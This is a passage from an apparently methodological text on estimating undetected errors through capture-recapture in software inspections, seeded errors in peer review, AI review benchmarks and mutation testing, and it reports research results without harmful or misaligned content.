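The Poisson assumption would be a serious problem for pull requests, which vary greatly in size. Suppose half of them average 5 errors and the other half average 15. The overall average is still 10, but the inspectors' counts now also rise and fall together because some pull requests are larger. The covariance is 3.5 times as high as the formula assumes, and the estimate drops to about 3 errors per pull request.

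## Inspection experiments with a known number of defects

Researchers have tested the accuracy of these estimates on documents whose errors they already knew. Inspectors list the errors they find in a document, and the researchers calculate an estimate from those lists and compare it with the true total.

They usually express the result as a relative error:

(estimated total − true total) / true total

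If a document contains 30 errors and the estimate is 24, the relative error is −20 percent. This can make the estimate look more useful than it is, because the organization wants to know how many errors the inspectors missed. If they found 20 of the 30, the estimate implies that they missed 4 when they actually missed 10.

### Requirements documents at NASA

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested six estimators on inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The data came from two experiments originally designed to compare ways of reading a document, one in 1994 with 12 inspectors and one in 1995 with 14. The inspectors read four requirements documents, which state in ordinary language what a program has to do. Two were 27-page specifications of ground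 software for satellites, with 15 to 18 errors. The other two were teaching examples, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, with 29 errors, and a 16-page one for a parking garage, with 27. The experimenters revised the documents between the two experiments, so Briand and colleagues count them as eight.

Before the inspections, the experimenters put real errors back into the documents. The errors in the teaching examples had been made during writing, and NASA's developers had found those in the satellite documents later in development. Each inspector worked alone, without a prescribed reading technique or a meeting afterwards. Two people did the matching, because the same error could appear in several places.

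Six to eight people read each document. To study smaller teams, Briand and colleagues treated every possible combination of a document's readers as a team. Six readers, for example, give 15 pairs, 20 teams of three and 15 teams of four. Across the eight documents there were 139 pairs, 211 teams of three and 195 teams of four. These teams provide less evidence than the same number of independent teams would, because they all come from 51 individual readings and many share members. Briand and colleagues therefore used one figure per document in their statistical tests, which leaves a sample of eight.

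They considered an estimator usable if its median relative error was at most 20 percent in either direction and it produced no extreme estimates, a standard they call somewhat subjective. No estimator met this standard with two or three inspectors. The table gives the median relative errors of the three steadiest estimators.

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | −36% | −28% |
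| Mt (for two inspectors, the overlap estimate) | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

For a document with 29 errors, a relative error of −45 percent means an estimate of 16. The overlap estimate could not be calculated for 27 of the 139 pairs, because the two inspectors found no error in common. The estimates were too low, as the mathematics predicts when some errors are harder to find than others.

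Chao's estimator for model Mh was closer to the truth at the median, but its estimates varied widely. Briand and colleagues used Chao's original 1987 formula, which lacks the factor (t − 1)/t and so, with two inspectors, estimates twice as many missed errors as the formula with that factor. The highest estimate for a pair of inspectors was about four times the true total, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true total. The formula also fails when no error was found by exactly two inspectors, unless one uses the replacement described in the previous section. The next table shows how often three estimators gave no result.

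| Estimator | Fewer than four inspectors | Four or more inspectors | Four inspectors, fewer than 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mh, jackknife | 0.5% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Mh, Chao | 12.8% | 3.9% | 20.2% |
| Mth, Chao | 6.2% (three inspectors only) | 0% | 15.7% |

With four or more inspectors, the estimators for model Mh had median errors of 5 to 16 percent. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for four or more experienced inspectors, with Chao's estimator as an alternative for five or more, when extreme estimates become less likely. Allowing for some defects being easier to find than others clearly improved the results, but also allowing for differences between inspectors added little. All the inspectors were experienced, however, and Briand and colleagues caution that a team mixing beginners and experts might need a model that includes these differences.

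The four-inspector rule has become the best-known result of this research, and its wording has softened over time. In an earlier version of the study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) advised against using the models with fewer than four inspectors. The 2001 version makes an exception for organizations that have shown the models to work in their own environment, and mentions a study by Miller in which some models did reasonably well with three. The rule is set at four because, with that many inspectors, the typical error on eight short documents fell below a limit the researchers had chosen. Individual teams' estimates could still be far off, and the highest with four inspectors was about four times the true total.

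The number of errors mattered less than the number of inspectors. Briand and colleagues repeated the calculations on random selections of 6 to 24 errors. The median error of the estimates hardly improved once a document had 12 or more errors, although extreme estimates became rarer.

Later work reached different conclusions about the best estimator. Ten years after the method was introduced to software, most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed had recommended the jackknife. Walia and Carver (2008), in *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates*, used data from 73 inspectors and preferred sample-coverage estimators. These estimate what share of the inspectors' combined chance of finding errors comes from the errors already found. If few reports describe an error that only one inspector noticed, this share is high and few errors should remain. *Investigation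 of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* supports the same choice, because in that study sample-coverage estimators needed the fewest inspectors to become accurate and precise.

### Corrections from past inspections

Because estimates are usually too low, Briand and colleagues tried scaling them up according to past errors. The jackknife's median error for pairs was −52 percent, so correcting it would mean multiplying each estimate by about 2.1. They calculated the factor for each document from the other documents, as an organization would have to do with a new one.

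The correction moved the median error over all documents close to zero, but it did not work for single documents. Suppose the jackknife gives 80 percent of the true total for one document and 30 percent for another. Multiplying by 2.1 gives 168 and 63 percent, so the first estimate is much too high and the second is still much too low. The variance of the relative errors also grows by the square of the factor, and for pairs it rose 3.7-fold.

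A fixed factor assumes that inspections are about equally thorough, but these varied widely. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists what each full group of readers found. In 1994, the group that read one of the satellite documents without a prescribed technique found 6 of its 18 errors. In 1995, another such group found all 15 errors in the revised version.

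In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) had inspectors search an ordinary text for 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. The plain estimate for model Mt was too low. To group errors of similar difficulty, they then sorted the errors into two classes by how many inspectors had found each one, and estimated each class separately. Dividing the classes at 40 percent of the inspectors improved the estimates, but they were still too low. Separating the errors that only one inspector had found from the rest gave estimates that were too high.

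The usual formula relies on overlap between inspectors, so it cannot estimate how many more errors there are of the kind that only one inspector found. That estimate needs a separate parameter, which Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, set from experience. They tested the method on C programs with 16 to 35 errors each, and the estimates were significantly better with the parameter than without it. The estimates without it were consistently too high, which Runeson and Wohlin attributed to inspectors having found nearly all the errors. Raising those estimates, as the spelling experiment suggested, would have made them worse.

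Padberg's own method uses past inspections more fully. For each past inspection whose true total is now known, it records the share of the errors that the team found and the spread of the individual inspectors' detection rates. For a new inspection, it calculates the same two values for each possible total and selects the totals whose values were most common in the past. In one example, six inspectors found 9, 7, 6, 13, 9 and 6 errors, 23 of them different. Totals of 29 and of 33 to 38 fitted the past inspections best, and the true total was 30.

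Padberg tested the method on 16 inspections from the NASA experiments by estimating each from the other 15, then divided the data by document type and repeated the estimates within each half. In one half, the average error was only 6.6 percent. In the other, the method flagged its estimates as unreliable, and Padberg discarded them. Neither the overlap estimate nor the jackknife provides this useful warning. But the test was easy, because the past inspections included others of the same document and Padberg divided the data only after seeing the first results.

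### Fitting a curve

Wohlin and Runeson proposed an alternative in 1998, the detection profile method, which needs no model of how inspectors find errors. It sorts the errors by how many inspectors found them, with the most frequently found error first, and draws a falling exponential curve through these numbers. The curve eventually drops below 0.5, meaning that less than half an inspector would find the next error. The last error before that point gives the estimated total. In an example from Briand and colleagues, the curve for error number x is

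5.155 × e^(−0.087x)

which is still above 0.5 at x = 26 but not at x = 27, so the estimate is 26 errors.

On the data that Wohlin and Runeson used, the method had a lower average error than the estimate for model Mt, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method can also fail badly after a thorough inspection. In one NASA inspection, a team of five found 13 of 15 errors, and at least two people found each of the 13. This overlap suggests few errors remained, but the fitted curve started high and fell slowly, reaching 0.5 only at about the 28th error.

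In their 1998 comparison, Briand and colleagues therefore allowed a straight line in place of the curve and added a procedure that chooses between curve fitting and capture-recapture for each inspection. The combination was about as accurate as either method alone and gave no extreme estimates. This matters because users may stop trusting a method that is occasionally wrong by a factor of four. But they tested the procedure on the same four satellite documents they had used to decide what to change. Padberg reviewed several of these studies and considered both curve fitting and capture-recapture too unreliable for practical use.

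### Asking the inspectors

A method that takes much less work is to ask inspectors what share of the errors they think they found. If an inspector lists 15 errors and guesses that this is 75 percent, the implied total is 20. The same total can be used for the whole team, so if the others found 3 further errors, the team has found 18 of an estimated 20.

In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) asked 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany to estimate how effective their own inspections had been. Each developer first used a one-page checklist to search one of three C programs of 375 to 666 lines. The programs contained 8, 10 and 11 errors. Most had been planted by the programs' authors or other experienced developers, who chose the kind of errors that testing usually finds.

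The median relative error was zero, but a quarter of the developers' guesses implied a total at least 25 percent too low, and another quarter implied one at least 21 percent too high. One developer, who normally worked on a different platform, was far too pessimistic. Experience with the language or the type of software did not measurably improve the guesses. In 1985, Selby had found some support for the idea, a correlation of 0.79 between the share of errors that code readers believed they had found and the share they had actually found.

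The median error of zero for single inspectors' guesses is hard to compare with the −45 percent for pairs' overlap estimates, because the two figures come from different people, documents and errors. El Emam and colleagues did not calculate capture-recapture estimates for their own inspections. They warn that a team behind schedule might exaggerate its guess to get a document accepted, and they recommend treating guesses as a starting point and combining them with capture-recapture in a Bayesian calculation.

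### Accept the work or inspect it again

An organization that uses the estimated total to decide on a second inspection can make the right decision even if the estimate is wrong. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of an organization that accepts a document if inspectors have found at least 57 percent of its errors. If they find 20 of 30 errors, or 67 percent, and the estimated total is 24, which implies 83 percent, the organization correctly accepts the document. If they find only 10 and the estimated total is 90, it correctly orders another inspection, although the estimate is three times the actual number.

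A slightly inaccurate estimate can also lead to the wrong decision. If inspectors find 16 of 30 errors and the estimated total is 27, the estimate is only 10 percent too low. But the organization then calculates that they found 59 percent of the errors instead of 53 percent, and it accepts a document it should have sent back.

To measure how often such decisions are right, El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors checking documents that each contained 30 errors. They varied the inspectors' skill, the share of errors that were hard to find, and how hard those were to find, and ran each of the 48 resulting settings 1,000 times. They recommend Chapman's version of the overlap estimate because it always gives an answer. Most of the others too often gave no estimate, because the two inspectors frequently found no error in common.

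The jackknife also produced an estimate in most runs, but with two inspectors it is useless for this decision. It adds half the number of errors that only one inspector found, so the estimated total cannot exceed 1.5 times the number found. The implied detection rate is therefore at least 67 percent, and an organization with a 57 percent threshold would accept every document.

Chapman's estimate did better, but at the 57 percent threshold its decision was still right less than half the time in 29 of the 48 settings. El-Emam and Laitenberger compare this with the usual practice of never reinspecting, but not with the opposite policy of always reinspecting. The results of that policy can be calculated from their figures, because one policy is right whenever the other is wrong.

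| Policy, with a 57% threshold | Right decisions, average over the 48 settings |
|---|---|
| Never inspect again | 24% |
| Follow Chapman's estimate | 47% |
| Always inspect again | 76% |

The averages depend on the choice of settings, in many of which the inspectors find very little, and they ignore the cost of a second inspection. Chapman's estimate beats the usual practice, which never orders a second inspection, mainly because most of the simulated documents needed one. In the nine settings where the inspectors typically found more than 57 percent of the defects, never reinspecting was right at least as often as the estimate, and up to 9 percentage points more often.

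The worst setting had two skilled inspectors and a document with 10 easy errors and 20 hard ones. Each inspector had a 72 percent chance of finding an easy error and an 8 percent chance of finding a hard one. In a typical run, each inspector finds 9 errors, including 5 that both find, so together they find 13. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 15.7 errors, which implies that they found 83 percent, but they actually found 43 percent. The decision was right in only 2 percent of the runs in this setting.

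A less accurate estimate of the total can still lead to the right decision more often. In one setting, the median estimate was 13 percent too low and the decision was right 44 percent of the time. In another, the median estimate was 30 percent too low, but the decision was right 60 percent of the time. The team in the first setting typically found 51 percent of the errors, which was so close to the threshold that a small error in the estimate could change the decision. The team in the second typically found 36 percent, which was further from the threshold.

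El-Emam and Laitenberger suggest that the decision should account for the uncertainty of the estimate. For the two skilled inspectors, the log-normal interval from the previous section runs from about 14 to 26 errors, which misses the true total of 30. But an organization that used the upper limit would calculate that the inspectors might have found only half of the errors, and would order another inspection. Using the upper limit leads to more second inspections, some of them unnecessary. Thelin and colleagues concluded from their tests that whether such intervals can be trusted depends on the circumstances.

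El Emam and colleagues also tested decisions based on the Bosch developers' guesses. The guesses made no difference with lenient thresholds, because accepting every document was already right. With strict thresholds, the guesses led to far better decisions than accepting every document. But nearly every document again needed a second inspection, so always ordering one would have done well without any guesses.

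### How complete the known totals were

All of these experiments used short documents with few errors. In a document with 15 errors, changing an estimate by one changes its relative error by 7 percentage points. The recommendations may not hold for documents with more errors. In a simulation with 100 errors and five inspectors, Vander Wiel and Votta found that the jackknife estimator, which Briand and colleagues recommend, tended to be much too high.

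The "known" totals are also less certain than the term suggests. Briand and colleagues give 29 errors for the cash machine and 27 for the parking garage, while Padberg, using the same experiments, gives 30 and 28. At Bosch, the developers reported some real errors that were not on the researchers' list. El Emam and colleagues added these and rechecked all the reports, so their totals include errors they learned about from the experiment and may still be incomplete.

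For the satellite documents, the list consists of errors found later in development, so any error that also escaped the later stages is missing from the total. Such errors are probably among the hardest to find, and leaving them out makes an estimate look more accurate than it is. An estimate of 23 is 15 percent too low for a document with 27 known errors, but 23 percent too low if the document contains three more that nobody noticed.

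In another respect, the experiments were easier than ordinary work. Briand and colleagues had a list of the errors, so false findings could not raise their estimates.

Finally, the experiments count all errors equally. El Emam and colleagues point out that finding a few critical errors in an inspection calls for a different response from finding many trivial ones. Two documents with the same estimated number of missed errors can therefore carry different risks. One could estimate the serious errors separately, but a document with 15 errors would have very few serious ones to compare.

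## Experiments that plant errors to test reviewers

The inspection experiments used known errors to test estimates of how many errors there were in total. Other researchers have planted errors to measure what share of them reviewers find. Much of the evidence comes from peer review, in which journals and conferences send scientific papers to outside experts. AI systems now also write these reviews, and researchers have begun to test them in the same way.

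### Journal reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took three published reports of randomized trials, disguised their origins, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. The 609 reviewers who agreed to take part knew the papers were part of a study. After reviewing the first paper, one randomly chosen group attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-teaching package and a third got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

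The reviewers missed most of the major errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the trial, reports that reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29 percent), 2.71 in the second (30 percent) and 3.0 in the third (33 percent). Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review. With so many reviewers, the averages are precise for these errors, but each rate comes from only nine errors, and another nine might have been much easier or harder to find.

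Training helped a little, as the average number of major errors found by each group shows.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found almost one more major error than untrained reviewers. On the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The untrained group's average rose by 0.58 errors between the two papers, more than half the effect of the training. The third paper's errors may have been easier to find, practice may have helped, or weaker reviewers may have dropped out, as they did after the first paper. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

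Detection rates varied widely between errors and between reviewers. In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did. Using a fictitious manuscript, Callaham, of the University of California, San Francisco, found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those rated poorly. A journal's average detection rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how many errors the few reviewers of a particular paper will catch.

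Some reviewers also stop before they have listed every error they could find. In another *BMJ* experiment, the editor Richard Smith planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of the 300, responded to Smith's account in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one.

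The detection rate for Greenhalgh's review is still three out of eight, since the journal did not learn of the other five errors from it. But Greenhalgh stopped because the paper was so bad. A reviewer who finds one serious error in an otherwise sound paper has less reason to stop, so a heavily seeded paper may give a lower detection rate than ordinary papers would. Planting many errors in one document narrows the confidence interval, but it may also change how people review the document.

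### People checking AI drafts

Physicians performed about as poorly in a small experiment with errors in AI-written text. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarizes the study, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. According to epocrates, a medical information service, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with the errors adequately, which means 25 to 35 percent did.

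The resemblance to the *BMJ* figures is probably a coincidence, because the errors and the tasks had little in common. The scoring also differed, since *BMJ* reviewers got credit for mentioning an error, while physicians had to correct it. A physician who noticed a problem but changed too little was therefore counted as having missed it. Counting corrections is more relevant for an organization that wants to know which errors get past its review.

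*For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot. AI reviewers also had trouble spotting omissions in an experiment that included many of them.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers. Litvak first listed 62 types of error, from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims, and spread the planted errors across them.

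The first version of the test failed because the models found the errors right away. Litvak then made harder ones, often by deleting text, such as a statistical transformation that one paper's analysis required or the sentence explaining how another study had calculated its main measure. The detection rates below therefore depend on Litvak's choice of errors, and the same systems would have scored far higher on the first set.

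Between March and June 2026, Litvak ran the papers through models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and through two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. In the table, "reasoning" and "thinking" refer to settings that make a model work through a problem longer before answering.

| System | Planted errors caught | Total findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 66 | 704 |
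| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The best system caught 71 of 100 errors, which gives a 95 percent interval of 61 to 79 percent for its detection rate. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because errors in the same paper are not independent tests. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors. He considers the general pattern more important than the ranking, because companies have upgraded their models since the runs.

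Pooling the findings of all the general-purpose models raised the number of errors caught to 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised it to 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, readers cannot tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the favorable ones. A careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, but none of the systems did. Litvak points to a related test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even though they had both the original and edited documents.

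The eleven systems together reported more than 3,600 findings, but none mentioned any of the seven omissions. If the omissions had been real errors, comparing the systems' reports could not have identified them. Litvak knew about them only from the record of planted errors, and having such a record is the main advantage of seeding over comparing reviewers.

### Errors across eight fields

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more automated version of this test. The researchers planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. The AI model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, discarded those that looked like typing mistakes or did not contradict anything in the paper. The strongest reviewers were expensive to run, so the researchers tested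 them on only 24 of the papers.

The best results came from OpenAIReview, an open-source system that checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. The table compares it with a single prompt that asks for all the paper's errors at once, and with Reviewer3. The first two columns both show results from GPT-5.5.

| Type of error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
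|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67% | 85% | 35% |
| False claims | 67% | 83% | 28% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Small changes to formulas and numbers | 46% | 47% | 19% |
| All errors | 60% | 72% | 27% |

OpenAIReview's advantage was largest for errors in the prose, which may contradict a passage several pages away. The running summary made almost no difference in detecting a changed sign or subscript. Six models run separately within OpenAIReview together caught 83.3 percent of the errors.

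Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. One of the researchers examined 40 of them by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. If the same proportions hold for all the planted errors, and GPT-5.5 flagged only valid ones, its 72 percent detection rate would correspond to 87 percent of the valid errors. A sample of 40 is too small to correct the rate with any confidence, but it shows that a test can underestimate a reviewer by counting invalid errors as missed.

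A bias in the other direction is also possible. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the models that wrote and selected the errors may share the habits of the models under test. The errors would then tend to be ones that AI reviewers notice, and the detection rate would overstate how often those reviewers catch the errors that matter most to human experts.

### How the instructions change the rate

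AI reviewers did far worse in Alharbi's (2026) audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and checked that each one was detectable, for example because a table still contradicted an altered number. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found only 12.1 percent of the errors when prompted for an ordinary review. They found 22.2 percent when the prompt also told them to check the paper's numbers and claims against its tables and figures.

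The two models also had different weaknesses. In ordinary reviews, Pixtral-Large found 20 to 36 percent of the numbers that contradicted a result elsewhere in the paper, while Qwen found 1 to 3 percent. Neither ever detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Giving the models the figures as well as the text lowered the detection rate. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

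The prompt also affects how many errors stronger models find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9 percent. A detailed 978-line prompt raised Gemini's rate to 37.3 percent and Claude's to 53.3 percent, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

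Access to tools helped only when the reviewer used them. The experiment included Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. It wrote no programs to check the astrophysics papers with the short prompt and 21 with the long one, but it never downloaded a cited paper with either. With the long prompt, it found 27 percent of the errors in how the astrophysics papers described their sources, while Skepthical, a review system by Zubeldia and colleagues that always consults the cited papers, found 47 percent. Skepthical's advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models already knew more of the literature.

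A detection rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and subject for which it was measured. An organization that changes its AI reviewer's prompt has to measure the rate again, even if the model stays the same.

### Deciding what counts as a catch

Each experiment had its own way of matching comments to planted errors. At the *BMJ*, two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer was in independently counted the planted errors that each review identified, and their counts agreed closely (correlation 0.91). The AI experiments produced too many comments for people to read them all, so AI models judged the matches.

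Nguyen and colleagues count a comment as a catch if it quotes roughly the passage that contains the planted error and a judge model gives its explanation at least 3 points out of 5 for how well it identifies the error. Changing how closely the quotation had to match made little difference to the results. But a reviewer who notices a contradiction between two passages and quotes the unaltered one may get no credit.

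Litvak's judge checked whether a finding exactly matched a planted error, and Litvak verified only a few of its decisions. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges from different companies and took the majority verdict. If the judges disagreed or were unsure, the finding was judged again with the full paper available. All three agreed in 93.5 percent of cases, which suggests that their verdicts were consistent but is weaker evidence that they were accurate, because judges can make the same mistake, just as two reviewers can miss the same error. The researchers compared the verdicts with a person's for only one paper.

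Alharbi required a review to identify both the location and nature of an error, then rechecked 63 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 58, or 92.1 percent. The effect of the five disagreements on the detection rate depends on their direction. The sample was balanced, with about 32 catches and 32 misses. If all five disagreements were catches that the judge should have rejected, the rate for ordinary reviews falls from 12.1 percent to about 10. If all five were misses that should have counted as catches, it rises to about 26 percent. The judge recorded so many misses that even a small share of them outnumbers the catches, so a lower detection rate depends more on the judge recognizing every catch.

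Alharbi used Pixtral-Large as the judge, although it had also proposed the errors and was one of the two reviewers. The judge was not told which model had written each review, and Alharbi's recheck found similar agreement for both reviewers. Still, using one model in all three roles could favor that model, and an outside judge would have been better.

### Why false findings have to count

If only catches count, a reviewer can improve its score by reporting every suspicion. Suppose it suspects ten passages, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a planted error. Reporting all ten adds, on average, two catches and eight comments that somebody has to read and reject. The detection rate rises even though the reviewer is no better at telling errors from sound work.

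Litvak's results fit this pattern. The systems with the most findings mostly caught the most errors, and the three with the fewest findings caught the fewest. GPT-5.5 is a partial exception because, with high reasoning, it caught more errors while making 192 fewer findings. Nobody checked the findings that did not match a planted error, including about 440 from GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, the best-performing version. Some of the unchecked findings must be real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many.

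OpenAIReview may also have detected more planted errors than a single prompt partly because it makes more comments. Nguyen and colleagues ran both on conference papers without planted errors. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview made about 22 comments on each of the weaker papers, and the single prompt made about 7. Reviewer3, by contrast, makes only a few high-priority comments per paper, so it cannot do well in a test with dozens of planted errors.

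A public version of OpenAIReview, which used a different model, provides some evidence about false findings. Its users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and an AI judge attributed 109 of the dislikes to false findings. Users voted on only 2.5 percent of the comments, so these numbers are better evidence of what annoyed users than of how often the system was wrong.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false findings by having each system review a copy of every paper without planted errors. These copies could still contain real errors, so they could not count every finding as false. They checked the findings with AI judges, Python calculations and algebra software, and defined the false-positive rate as the share that were clearly false. They did not count ambiguous findings as false and left out the reviewers' more tentative comments, so the rate understates the burden on a human reader.

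For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the findings were clearly false. On the astrophysics papers, 2.8 percent of Skepthical's findings were clearly false, and it also had the highest detection rate there, 70.6 percent. Findings about mathematics were the least reliable. Of those made by the stronger systems, 30 percent were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

The false-positive rate can mislead because it can rise even when the number of false findings falls. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false findings from 12 to 9, but its total findings fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9 to 13 percent. An organization needs the share to correct an estimate of total errors, and the number to gauge how much work the false findings will cause.

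### From a detection rate to a total

*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both quantities that the seeding formula needs, using an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system found 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate sample of 60 papers, it reported 316 possible mistakes, of which human researchers confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent.

If the system finds real mistakes as readily as planted ones, the 263 confirmed mistakes are 60 percent of the total. The 60 papers would then contain about 438 mistakes, and the system would have missed about 175 of them, or roughly three per paper. Counting all 316 reports, including the false ones, would have raised the estimated total to 527. With only 90 planted mistakes, the detection rate could plausibly be from 50 to 70 percent, so the system could have missed between about 115 and 266 mistakes.

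Nguyen and colleagues' results illustrate how much such an estimate also depends on planting errors with the same mix of types as the real ones. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 72 percent of all their planted errors. If its detection rate for each type stayed the same, it would find only about 55 percent of the errors in a paper where four fifths were small changes to formulas and numbers and the rest were false claims.

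Litvak suggests using the detection rate for each type of error to estimate how common that type is in real papers. If reviewers catch 10 percent of some type, the true number would be ten times the number they report. This applies the seeding formula separately to each type. Like the 1977 calculation for hard errors, it cannot estimate errors that no reviewer catches, such as Litvak's seven omissions.

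The detection rate for a type of error in one experiment is a poor guide to the rate in another. The system in *To Err Is Human* found 67 percent of mathematical errors, the easiest of four types for it. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, changes to formulas and numbers were the hardest type for the best reviewer. The two experiments used different systems and different errors, so a label such as "mathematical" is not enough to predict how hard an error will be to find.

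The estimate for the 60 AI papers depends just as much on how hard the planted mistakes were to find. If the system finds real mistakes only half as often as planted ones, the papers contain about 877 mistakes and it missed 614 of them rather than 175.

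## Comparisons of planted errors with real ones

Seeding gives the right total only if reviewers find planted errors as often as real ones. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a chapter of a software testing textbook, compares planted errors to chub and real errors to trout in the same lake. A wildlife service that tags some chub can estimate the number of chub from later catches, but not the number of trout unless trout are equally easy to catch. The service could tag trout instead, but an organization cannot put a real error back and have the same reviewers find it as if for the first time.

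To compare planted errors with real ones, researchers need real errors that someone has already found and recorded. Most comparisons measure how often tests detect each kind of error, and few involve reviewers. This matters because tests run the program, whereas reviewers read it. A wrong minus sign may make every test fail and still be easy to overlook when reading the code.

### An early experiment

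Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested simple rules for planting errors. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarizes the experiment. The researchers started with 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how hard each planted error was to find by the average time its version ran before failing, since an error that rarely causes a failure is hard to find by testing.

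Some planted errors were easy to find and others extremely hard, and the same was true of the errors already in the programs. The summary presents this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult. But the two groups could cover the same range of difficulty and still have different proportions of easy and hard errors. For example, 90 percent of the planted errors could be easy, but only 40 percent of the real ones.

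Two other assumptions failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so planted errors can match real ones in type and still be easier or harder to find. Planted errors also occasionally corrected real ones. For instance, if a loop runs one step too far, a planted error that shortens it by one step would fix it. The record would then list a planted error that no reviewer can find, and the real error would be gone.

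A real error can also hide a planted one. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a short program in which deleting a statement should have changed the output on a particular test but did not, because the original program already failed that test in the same way. One of the chapter's authors had used the program regularly and believed it was correct.

### Mutation testing

Much of the later research uses *mutants*, which are copies of a program that each contain one small, automatically made change. A tool makes these changes by applying a rule called a mutation operator, such as replacing < with <= or deleting a statement, and it produces a separate mutant for each place the rule fits. Programmers mainly use mutants to judge a test suite, a collection of tests for one program. They run the suite on every mutant, and the share it detects is called the mutation score. This score is a detection rate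 for planted errors, with a test suite in place of the reviewer.

Mutants are easy to make, and other researchers can reproduce them exactly. However, some of them are not errors. In one example from *Fault-Based Testing*, a program stops when a counter is greater than or equal to a limit, and the mutant stops only when the two are equal. The counter rises one step at a time, so both versions stop at the same point. No method can identify all such *equivalent mutants* automatically, and any that remain look like missed errors. The chapter's test suite detected one of four mutants, or 25 percent. Removing an equivalent mutant raised the score to one of three, or 33 percent.

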